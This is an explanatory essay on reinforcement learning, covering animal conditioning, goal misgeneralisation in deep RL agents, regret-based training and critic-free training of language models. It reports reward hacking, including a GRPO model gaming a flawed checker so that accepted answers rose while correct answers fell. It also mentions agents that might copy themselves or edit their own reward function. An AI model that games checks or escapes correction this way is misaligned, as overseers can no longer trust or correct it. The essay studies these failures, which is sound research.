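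Stored values and planning don't fully explain the rats' behaviour. If a rat has one value for the state "the lever is out", that value is the same whether it then walks to the lever or to the tray, so it gives the rat no reason to prefer the lever. Walking to the lever also puts the rat in the wrong place when the food arrives. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that accounts for this preference by attaching values to objects in the scene, such as the lever and the tray. A TD error changes the value of the object the rat's last action was aimed at.

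In this model, the lever has an advantage because it is present only when food is on its way. The tray is there all the time. Between trials the rat visits it and finds it empty, and its value falls. The model then mixes these object values with the results of planning:

score of an action = (1 − ω)A + ωV

Here V is the value of the object the action is aimed at, and A is how far the action falls short of the best one according to the rat's plan (0 for the best action, negative for the others). The weight ω differs from rat to rat. Planning favours the tray because a rat already there when the pellet drops doesn't have to travel to it.

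Suppose planning values the lever at 0.1 less than the tray, and the object values are 0.6 for the lever and 0.2 for the tray. The tray then scores 0.2ω and the lever 0.6ω − 0.1(1 − ω), so the lever scores higher in any rat with ω above 0.2. If the tray's object value rises to 0.5, the lever scores higher only when ω is above 0.5. The same rat, with ω at 0.3, would therefore sign-track in the first case and goal-track in the second.

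The two types may arise without planning. *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking* splits the reward prediction into one part for the cue and one for the place where food arrives. In simulated goal-trackers, the food-location part dominates but levels off at a lower value, so the TD error is smaller at the cue and larger at the food. The lasting dopamine response to the pellet therefore doesn't prove that goal-trackers plan.

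The object-value model predicts that more rats will goal-track when there is less time between trials, because a rat then has fewer chances to find the tray empty and the tray keeps more of its value. Cinotti and colleagues simulated this by cutting the tray's value between trials by 1 per cent for short intervals and 10 per cent for long ones, figures they chose by hand for illustration. They report that an experiment by Lee and colleagues confirmed the prediction in rats, but point out that the effect depends only on the object values and so does not establish that rats combine these with planning. Even so, an experimenter can shift rats from the lever towards the tray by shortening the wait between trials, without changing the food or how reliably the lever predicts it.

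## Which proxies deep reinforcement learning agents pursue

Researchers have to infer what a deep reinforcement learning agent is pursuing from where it goes, much as experimenters do with a rat. But they can also retrain the agent from scratch with one detail of the task changed, and read its critic's values directly. Langosco and colleagues did both in experiments first posted in 2021 and published in 2022.

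### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Their definition starts with an agent trained on a reward function R, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, after some aspect of the environment changes, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward function R′, its behavioural objective. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the network to represent R′.

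To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ (tau), which is the record of the states an agent passes through and the actions it takes. One explanation is that something with a goal produced it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

The sum runs over all the reward functions under consideration. η(R) is the prior probability of each, and p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce this trajectory. The other explanation is that a "device" produced it, meaning a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without regard to any goal:

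p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average over the trajectories it produces there.

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, with trajectories they generated using set rules. The formula gave a probability of over 99.9 per cent that a goal-directed agent had produced a trajectory leading reliably to the goal's former square. The probability fell to about 7 per cent for a trajectory that wandered at random until it happened to cross a memorised path. The second case is a loss of competence, so the formula separates the two kinds of failure, at least when they are this clear. In larger environments the sums are too large to compute, and the prior over goals is hard to choose. In their video-game experiments, the researchers therefore proposed a plausible R′ for each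 agent after seeing what it did.

In reward hacking, an agent exploits a badly specified reward function and scores well on it, as the agent that stayed on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* did. An agent that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly on the reward function it learned from, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when that function is correctly specified.

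### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Training ran for 200 million time steps, with γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. The networks took the screen as input and had no memory of earlier frames.

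The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 changed levels. It got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could easily account for the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

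When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. The network and training method could therefore produce an agent that goes for the coin. But when the coin was always at the end of the level, going right earned just as much reward as going for the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, tried to settle the ambiguity after training. Their system used 50 changed levels, without receiving any reward, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right and one for getting the coin. A person chose one of them, and after further training on it the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The result is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary.

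It isn't clear that the original agent detects the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when its choice of action was uncertain. It did so most often at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. They then trained a second network, in the changed levels, to decide when to hand over control. With the raw screen as input, this network did so 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the original agent's internal features as input, it did so 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent, mostly near ledges.

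Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since ledges may have been easier for the second network to use than faint information about the coin. In the earlier experiment, maps of which pixels affected the critic also occasionally highlighted the coin. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, the agent runs past the coin because it has never learned to tell the coin from its surroundings, not because it prefers the wall.

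### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to value the end of the level, and the pixel maps suggested that it valued the wall in particular.

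The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so if the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right. The actor was therefore pursuing a different proxy (moving right) from the one the critic valued (being at the wall).

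Within this single trained system, what had high learned value differed from what the agent acted to obtain, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic's values would have given the wrong answer. The critic supplies the error, δ, during training but has no part in choosing actions afterwards. With further training, passing through the wall would have taken the agent from a high value to a lower one, and the negative δ would have trained the actor to stop doing it. The actor had never received such an error because in the original levels the wall was solid and touching the coin ended the level.

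### Corners, colours and keys

In the first maze task, the agent controlled a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training but in a random place during the test, and the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The researchers found this somewhat surprising.

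In the second maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on a fixed location. It was then tested in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines or yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with either goal.

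In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes, then gave them pairs of objects they had never seen together. Shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also consistent enough that a single score for each object, based on some of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. An agent's behaviour outside training can thus be orderly enough to look like a set of preferences, even though its training never required it to choose between two rewarded objects.

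In the last of Langosco and colleagues' video-game tasks, the agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests brings reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

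Keys would have a high learned value because chests outnumber them in training. In a maze with, say, three keys and six chests, every key opens a chest, so each key is worth nearly a full reward. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the fourth key is worth nothing. An agent that still treats every key as worth a chest has outdated information about keys, but it need not have stopped pursuing chests, which it continues to open.

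The detours also lose the agent little reward. With γ at 0.999, a 30-step detour before the last chest reduces that chest's discounted reward by about 3 per cent. The agent loses much more only when it leaves a chest unopened. "Collect all the keys, then open the chests" describes much of its behaviour about as well as "collect as many keys as possible", and only the episodes where it chased the keys in its inventory clearly favour the second description.

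### How the proxies relate to reward

If trained agents came to pursue stand-ins for reward because the prediction error moves to earlier cues, we should expect their proxies to be earlier cues, as the tone is for the juice. Most of them are something else:

| Task | What the agent pursued | Relation to the reward in training | An earlier signal of reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, actor | Moving right | The direction in which the coin always lay | No |
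| CoinRun, critic | The end wall (high value) | Beside the coin | No |
| Maze with cheese | Top right corner | The place where the cheese always was | No |
| Maze with two objects | Yellow | A visible property of the rewarded object | No |
| Keys and chests | Keys | A necessary step before each reward | Yes |

The entry for moving right is open to argument. The agent's behaviour is better described as following a direction that had always led to the coin than as pursuing an earlier sign of the coin. An agent that had adopted such a sign would stop at it or seek it out again, but this one went past the place where the coin had always been. On the other hand, each step to the right comes before the coin and brings it closer, so value rises along the way.

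Keys are the proxy most like the tone in the dopamine experiments, because the agent needs a key to open a chest, so a key predicts reward. But the shift of the prediction error from reward to cue isn't needed to explain the result, since a Monte Carlo learner would give keys the same value as a temporal-difference learner does.

One of the four video-game tasks fits the description "earlier predictor becomes goal", but only in part, because the agent kept opening chests. This is weak evidence of how common such proxies are, since the researchers built each task to produce a particular kind of proxy. The other three tasks do show that goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on an earlier cue. In all four, the training levels gave the agent little or no reason to distinguish the proxy from the reward.

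### Rare levels and minimax regret

Two per cent of varied levels made a great difference in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why a little variety may not always be enough. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall well short on the true reward. Among mazes, only those with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

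Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate.) An agent that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. If 1 level in 100 is distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best, it can stop at this one. If the agent is then deployed where 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy lowers its return by more than 0.5 in each, its average return is more than 0.45 below the best. The theorem proves only that training can end this way. Whether it does depends on which policies are easier for the network to learn.

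One remedy researchers have studied is to train the agent to minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the highest return possible in a level minus the agent's return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore keep giving the mouse mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

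Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε (epsilon) of the lowest possible, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, including any it is later deployed on.

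The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Training has to be able to reach the distinguishing levels, and the reward function has to be correct in those levels. The adversary also has to find the levels with the highest regret, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if it finds levels with nearly the highest regret. If the agent cannot see everything relevant about a level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee can become much weaker.

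Their experiments used three maze tasks. Two were versions of the corner and key tasks, and in the third the cheese usually sat on a dish, which was the proxy. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on levels drawn at random in fixed proportions, pursued the proxy unless enough levels distinguished it from the goal. The threshold was about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and key tasks and about 1 per cent in the dish task, so there is evidently no fixed percentage that is safe for every task. The agents that did badly still reached the corner or the dish, or carried around more keys than they could use, so they had not simply become incompetent.

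Regret-based training generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, every version worked when such levels made up 1 per cent of the total. The most advanced version stores high-regret levels, makes edited copies of them, and uses a solver to calculate the best possible return in each level. It worked in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it worked only if the edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

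Without the solver, a program has to estimate the best possible return. In the key task, it used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. An agent seldom gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked smaller than it was. With this estimate, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) have since proposed an estimate that is better at finding difficult levels, especially in large environments. They aim to improve generalisation overall, though, and a difficult level does not necessarily distinguish a proxy from the true reward.

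### Whether mistakes correct themselves

All of these methods try to prevent the mistake before the agent is deployed. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, considers agents that learn throughout their lives and use a critic to judge their plans. The critic can misjudge plans in new situations, so the agent may carry out a plan that brings no reward. The reward function then corrects the critic. In the comments, Byrnes concluded that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself and that another commenter was overstating the problem.

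Byrnes allows two exceptions. First, correction comes too late if the agent does something irreversible, such as copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function. Second, an agent may avoid the situation that would correct it. Byrnes's example is a person who stays away from an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person expects addiction to be bad, never takes the drug, and so never gets the reward that would change this expectation. Most people are glad to avoid addiction this way, but a programmer might not want an agent to avoid the reward they had specified.

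The second exception suggests that agents correct values that are too high more readily than values that are too low. An agent that overvalues the corner of a maze goes there, finds no reward, and lowers its estimate, but an agent that undervalues something stays away and doesn't find out that its estimate is too low. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level where the standard CoinRun agent stayed on the left, short of some monsters, and so never reached a coin near them. An agent that behaved like this while learning would not get the reward it needed to learn that the coin was worth the risk.

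The other commenter replied that Byrnes was thinking of cases that are only slightly new, and that in cases far from anything in training, the reward function may not favour any answer. The commenter's example was that a person can come to value all sentient minds, whatever they are made of, or only happy biological humans, and our innate reward system doesn't discourage either conclusion. Byrnes disagreed about this example, because he thinks that just believing a computer program is suffering could trigger an innate response. He agreed that nobody can write a reward function that reliably evaluates an AI's behaviour all the way to superintelligence. He also thought they disagreed partly because the commenter was picturing an agent that is trained and then deployed, but the commenter denied picturing this.

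The maze with two objects is a simple version of the commenter's case. If the programmers have never decided what a red line or a yellow gem is worth, no reward can correct the agent, however long it keeps learning. CoinRun fits Byrnes's argument better. If the agent kept learning in the changed levels, every level that ended at the wall without a coin would produce a negative prediction error, and the wall would lose its value. The agent would still have to learn to respond to the coin. The experiment in which 2 per cent of levels were varied shows that a network can learn this from the start of training, but Langosco and colleagues did not retrain agents that had already learned to run right.

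An occasional reward is also not enough to correct an agent. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents under ordinary training met levels that distinguished the proxy from the true goal, acted on the proxy there, lost reward, and went on learning. When such levels were rare enough, the agents still pursued the proxy at the end of training. In the dish task, much longer training helped only slightly. Byrnes's argument works best when an agent has moved to a world where its mistakes are common, because most of its experience then corrects them. A mistake that rarely comes up, or that loses as little reward as a detour for a spare key, may survive much further learning.

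Brown and Young trained 96 agents to reach one object and then another. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's other feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how this could happen. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features equally until they add up to a fixed target, say 4. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red ring then starts with a value of 2 because it is red, so training on it raises "red" to 3 and "ring" to 1. The red ring is now worth 4, but the red cross is worth 5, because no cross appeared in the second stage to bring the value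 of "cross" down. The model therefore predicts that the agent will prefer its old goal to the new one.

The ring gains little value for the same reason Kamin's rats learned little about the added sound. Brown and Young cite psychological models of associative learning as an inspiration. The full model, which lets some features gain value faster than others, predicted the agents' choices well, but a version that ignored training order did nearly as well, so order probably matters less than this example suggests. Each agent was also trained only once, with one kind of network and one training method. Even so, continued learning left old values in place where the new training gave no reason to change them.

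### When the weights are frozen

Langosco and colleagues froze their agents' weights during testing, so the agents could no longer learn. A CoinRun agent that found no coin at the wall would run to the wall again in the next level. A network with memory might change its behaviour within an episode even with frozen weights, but these networks had no memory. The tests therefore show the behaviour that training had produced, but not how long it would last in an agent that kept learning.

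Freezing the weights removes the correction that Byrnes relies on. The agent can then repeat an ordinary, reversible mistake any number of times, even when a reward function would register it, so the commenter's point about cases without corrective reward extends to every case. Someone would have to notice the failure and retrain the agent, or the agent would have to recognise that something was wrong and ask for help. Trinh and colleagues found that asking for help improved their CoinRun agent's results. But when the agent used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask, it did worse than an agent that asked at random moments, probably because it mostly waited until it had reached the wall.

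## What changes when a deep network does the learning

The worked examples so far gave every state its own entry in a table, so correcting one value didn't change the others. A program that learns to play a game from the screen can't use a table like this, because it may never see exactly the same picture twice. Instead it uses function approximation, which means computing each value from features of what it sees, with adjustable weights that all states share. A deep network is a function approximator that can have billions of weights and learns the features itself.

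Shared weights let an agent handle situations it has never encountered. They also mean the agent has to divide the credit among several features when reward follows a scene that contains them.

### Two features that always appear together

Suppose an agent always sees two features, A and B, together, and a reward of 1 follows. The input codes A with strength 2 and B with strength 1, as if A were large and bright and B small and dim. The value of the scene is

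V = 2w_A + w_B

where w_A and w_B are the weights. The TD error is δ = 1 − V, and the learner changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature:

w_A ← w_A + 2αδ

w_B ← w_B + αδ

Let α be 0.1 and both weights start at 0. On the first trial δ is 1, so the weights become 0.2 and 0.1, and the scene's value is 0.5. On the second trial δ is 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The weights settle at 0.4 and 0.2. Feature A then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the value, and B contributes 0.2. The learner uses a feature's strength both to adjust its weight and to compute the value, so a feature coded twice as strongly gets four times the credit.

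The two features appeared at the same time, so the division doesn't depend on which came first. It doesn't depend on bootstrapping either, because every update changes the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, whatever the size of the error. A Monte Carlo learner would therefore also arrive at 0.8 and 0.2.

Any pair of weights with 2w_A + w_B = 1 would predict the reward just as well, including w_A = 0 and w_B = 1, which gives B all the credit. Nothing in the training data favours one pair over another, so the outcome depends on the strengths and the initial weights.

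When the features are separated and the reward depends on B alone, the agent still values A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, so it goes to A and gets nothing. This is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, and it didn't require any error to move to an earlier cue. If the agent's weights are frozen, it goes to A every time. If it keeps learning, A's value falls to 0.48, 0.288 and 0.173 over three visits, after which the agent tries B and finds the reward.

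The correction is much slower when the features rarely appear separately. If A appears alone, without reward, on 1 training trial in 100, each of these trials reduces A's value by 40 per cent. The ordinary trials that follow bring the total back to 1 and restore four-fifths of A's loss, leaving a net loss of 8 per cent. A's value drops below B's only after six trials of A alone, or about 600 training trials, whereas the agent predicted the reward for the joint scene almost perfectly after ten. Something similar may have happened to the agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues that kept pursuing a proxy although some of their training levels contradicted it.

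### Overshadowing and blocking

Psychologists call this uneven division of credit overshadowing. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in one season, a distinctive smell. The smell is easier to notice, so the squirrel learns to find the fruit by smell. When it passes the tree in another season, without the smell, it doesn't recognise the shape as a sign of food.

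The standard account is the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which *How common is a common error term?* sets out. On each trial, a cue's associative strength changes by a learning rate times the gap between the associative strength the outcome can support and the sum for all the cues present. Because the cues share this error, what one gains is no longer available to the others. The linear learner above follows the same rule, with a learning rate four times higher for A than for B. According to *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy*, researchers usually take a cue's salience in animals to be the total neural activity that represents it, which is close to what "strength" means in the example.

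Blocking, which Kamin found in rats, also follows from the shared error. If the agent first learns about B alone until B is worth 1, the later joint trials produce no error, and A gains nothing although it is the stronger feature. A shorter head start has a smaller effect:

| Training before A and B appear together | Final value of A | Final value of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B alone, until it is worth 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
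| B alone, until it is worth 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dopamine neurons respond as this account predicts. Schultz reports that their firing does not dip when a blocked cue appears and no reward follows, whereas it would dip if the animal had expected one. If a reward does follow, they fire as they would to an unexpected reward. Error-sharing may not fully explain blocking in animals, though. *PALMS* (2026) simulates blocking with both the Rescorla–Wagner model and a rival in which animals learn how much attention each cue deserves.

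Blocking is evidence that a learner corrects errors, but they need not be TD errors. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) proves that in linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, an update that corrects a prediction error produces blocking, while one that strengthens whatever occurs together does not. Animals and networks are therefore quite similar here, but the similarity comes from a rule that ordinary supervised learning also follows, with no reward and no sequence of states.

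### Which features deep networks learn first

Nobody sets the strengths of the features in a deep network by hand. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) borrows two terms to describe features. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it agrees with the right answer. Its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. Availability is harder to define, and some researchers judge it by whether a pattern varies slowly across the input, others by how easily a simple classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. In the two-feature example, A and B have the same predictivity, but A is more available.

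A network can ignore a predictive feature entirely when another is more available. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Harshay Shah and others, who joined images of handwritten numerals to photographs. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the pair. The networks used only the numeral, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks also ignored the photograph.

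This preference depends on the design of the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar pairs and changed only the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies to its input. One function made networks rely more on the numeral, and another made them rely more on the photograph. With enough training, though, the networks still came to rely mainly on the simpler half.

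The linear example may understate the problem. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which nonlinear networks, especially deeper ones, favoured available features too much and linear models did not. In our example, feature strength led the linear learner to give A four times the credit only because many sets of weights fit the data equally well. If A and B sometimes disagree, a single set of weights is best, and a linear learner will eventually reach it, however strongly the input codes each feature.

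More data can also change which feature a network uses. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and its exceptions. A simple shortcut that is right 95 per cent of the time needs a short rule and a list of exceptions. With 100 examples the list has about 5 entries. With a million it has about 50,000, and a longer but more accurate rule makes the total description shorter. As the data grew, their networks switched from shortcuts to complex features in the order this predicts. If the shortcut never fails in training, more data adds no exceptions and so does not favour the more complex rule.

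These experiments used image classifiers, but agents trained on reward show similar preferences. In Brown and Young's mazes, the shape of a cross had the most influence on what agents later pursued, and the colour black had the least. Brown and Young compare the way established features hindered the learning of new ones to gradient starvation, in which the features a network already relies on leave little error for it to learn others from. Knowing which features of the rewarded scenes are easiest for the network to learn therefore helps predict which proxy an agent will pick up. When the features appear also matters, but timing would not have helped predict the proxy in CoinRun, because the wall stood next to the coin.

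### Value without a history of reward

A tone gains value because reward has followed it, but when states share weights, a state can have a high value the first time an agent sees it. For example, the linear learner assigns a value of 0.8 to any new scene that contains A alone. The model that Brown and Young fitted to their agents also has this property, because training on one object raises the value of another in proportion to how similarly the network treats them. Training on one feature could also make agents value a different feature more, or less. An agent may therefore pursue something that has never preceded reward, only because it resembles something that has.

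Value spreads over time in the same way. In the chain of a tone, two waiting states and a drop of juice, suppose the tone and the two waiting states each have one feature of their own and all share another ("the tone has sounded"). Every feature has strength 1, and α is 0.25. The first drop of juice raises the value of the last waiting state to 0.5, as before. Half of that gain comes from the shared feature, so the values of the other two states rise to 0.25 at the same time. The onset of the tone therefore first produces an error on the second trial, rather than on the fourth as it did with a table.

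Experience replay can remove the movement. Many agents store their past steps and train on random samples of them. If a tabular learner replays its first trial repeatedly before the second begins, all three states can reach a value of nearly 1. When the tone next sounds, almost all of the error occurs at its onset, and an observer who recorded errors only during real trials would see the response jump from the juice to the tone. Long multi-step returns have much the same effect, as the comparison of different values of λ showed.

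Approximation can also make TD learning fail in a way that has no counterpart in the table. Imagine two states that share one weight w. The first is worth w and the second 2w. The first leads to the second, the episode then ends, and there is no reward anywhere, so the correct w is 0. With γ at 0.9, the error on leaving the first state is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

With α at 0.1, this update raises w by 8 per cent. That moves the first state's value towards its target, but it also raises the second state's value, which moves the target further away. The update on leaving the second state, which has the larger feature, lowers w by 40 per cent. If the agent makes both updates equally often, w shrinks to 0. If the training data contain only the first step, repeated many times, w grows by 8 per cent with each update and, starting from 1, exceeds 2,000 after 100 updates.

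Sutton and Barto call the three conditions that together cause this failure the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy training (learning from experience that the current policy did not generate). Removing any one of them prevents the failure here. A table would leave the second state's value unchanged, a Monte Carlo learner would use the true return of 0, and an agent that learned from its own complete episodes would make both updates.

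An agent that followed such runaway values would head for states that had never been paired with reward. This is a failure of learning, so it would be misleading to call those states a stand-in for reward. But it shows that a high learned value in a deep network can have causes that the tone example leaves out. PPO is less prone to this problem because it trains on fresh experience and usually relies on long returns.

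### What remains of the critic after training

A monkey's dopamine neurons keep firing, and presumably driving learning, for as long as it lives. An actor-critic program uses its critic only during training, and deleting the critic afterwards does not change the program's behaviour. The critic's value estimates can therefore affect the trained agent only through how they shaped the actor's policy during training.

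Some critics could not run after training because they need information that nobody supplies for the problems a deployed model faces. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with critics that were given information hidden from the actor. In mathematics, the critic received the reference answer and a worked solution, and in computer tasks it received the tests that would grade the result.

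This argument doesn't apply to agents whose value estimates directly determine their actions for as long as they run. A Q-learning agent, for example, has no separate actor and picks whichever action has the highest estimated return. Agents that use a critic to choose between plans, like those Byrnes considers, also act directly on their value estimates. In both cases, errors in the estimates can directly change the agent's behaviour.

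### Training without a critic

Many language models now learn from reward without any critic. The most common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, a grader scores them, and training compares each score with the others:

advantage = (score of this answer − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the right answer more probable, including the ones that contributed nothing. If all four answers get the same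 score, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO arguably has a prediction error, because it compares each answer's reward with the group's mean, which is an estimate of the reward to expect from the question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. But the comparison happens once, after the answers are complete. GRPO has no estimates for the states along the way, so no error can pass from one state to the next or move to an earlier cue.

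Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Dropping the critic saved memory and made training simpler, and developers doubted that critics were accurate. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls GRPO the predominant algorithm in recent research on agents. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights that made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per training step, with one advantage for each attempt.

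Critics are coming back into use, however. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, which is wasteful when some take far longer than others. Their method uses a single attempt and a critic, and it helped train the open model GLM-5.2. In their experiments, the critic learns from full outcomes, as a Monte Carlo learner does. The actor's λ depends on the length of the answer and would be about 0.9999 for 10,000 tokens.

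The comparison in Wei and colleagues suggests that whether to use a critic depends largely on the computing power available. PPO, which has a critic, generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but no longer led at 1,024. In their simpler control tasks, removing bootstrapping from PPO hardly changed the results. All of these papers describe open models or research systems, and companies that keep their methods private may train differently.

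### Proxies without a travelling error

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with GRPO to use web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and usually called for a search, and the rest were mathematical and usually called for Python. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then put the tag in front of mathematics problems.

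On a set of school-level problems, the model trained with tags searched the web 40.1 per cent of the time when the tag was present and 0.9 per cent when it was absent. A model trained without tags searched 1.5 per cent of the time when it saw one. On harder problems, the model trained with tags searched 22.6 per cent of the time with the tag and 2.7 per cent without it. The model had learned to search partly in response to the tag, although the kind of question had indicated equally well when to search.

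Attaching programming tags to the mathematics questions produced little unnecessary use of Python. During training, the model had improved a great deal on the factual questions but hardly at all on the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. The content of the tag also mattered, since programming tags on the factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points. A model trained on a great deal of web text presumably learns a tag as a cue for searching more readily when the tag already suggests the web.

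The two-feature example shows how this can happen without a critic. Suppose an actor uses its own weights on A and B to compute a score for an action. Training uses only the final score the action earns. When that is above the group's average, training raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature. If the weights start at zero, A again ends up with four times as much influence as B.

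The experiment provides only limited evidence about goals. The tag set off an action, but nothing suggests that the model would have sought out tags. The model also still usually solved the problem, by ignoring the search results. In the terms of the rat experiments, this looks more like responding to a cue than working to obtain one. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) comes closer to showing a misgeneralised goal. It trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A, and they came to pursue that position instead of the right answer.

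Reward hacking can also occur without a critic. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO, which has no critic, to train a model against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

The GRPO results show that a model can learn a proxy without a travelling error. Bootstrapping could still make some proxies more likely than others, but none of these studies tested this by training the same model with and without a critic and comparing the proxies it learned.

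### Signals of value inside language models

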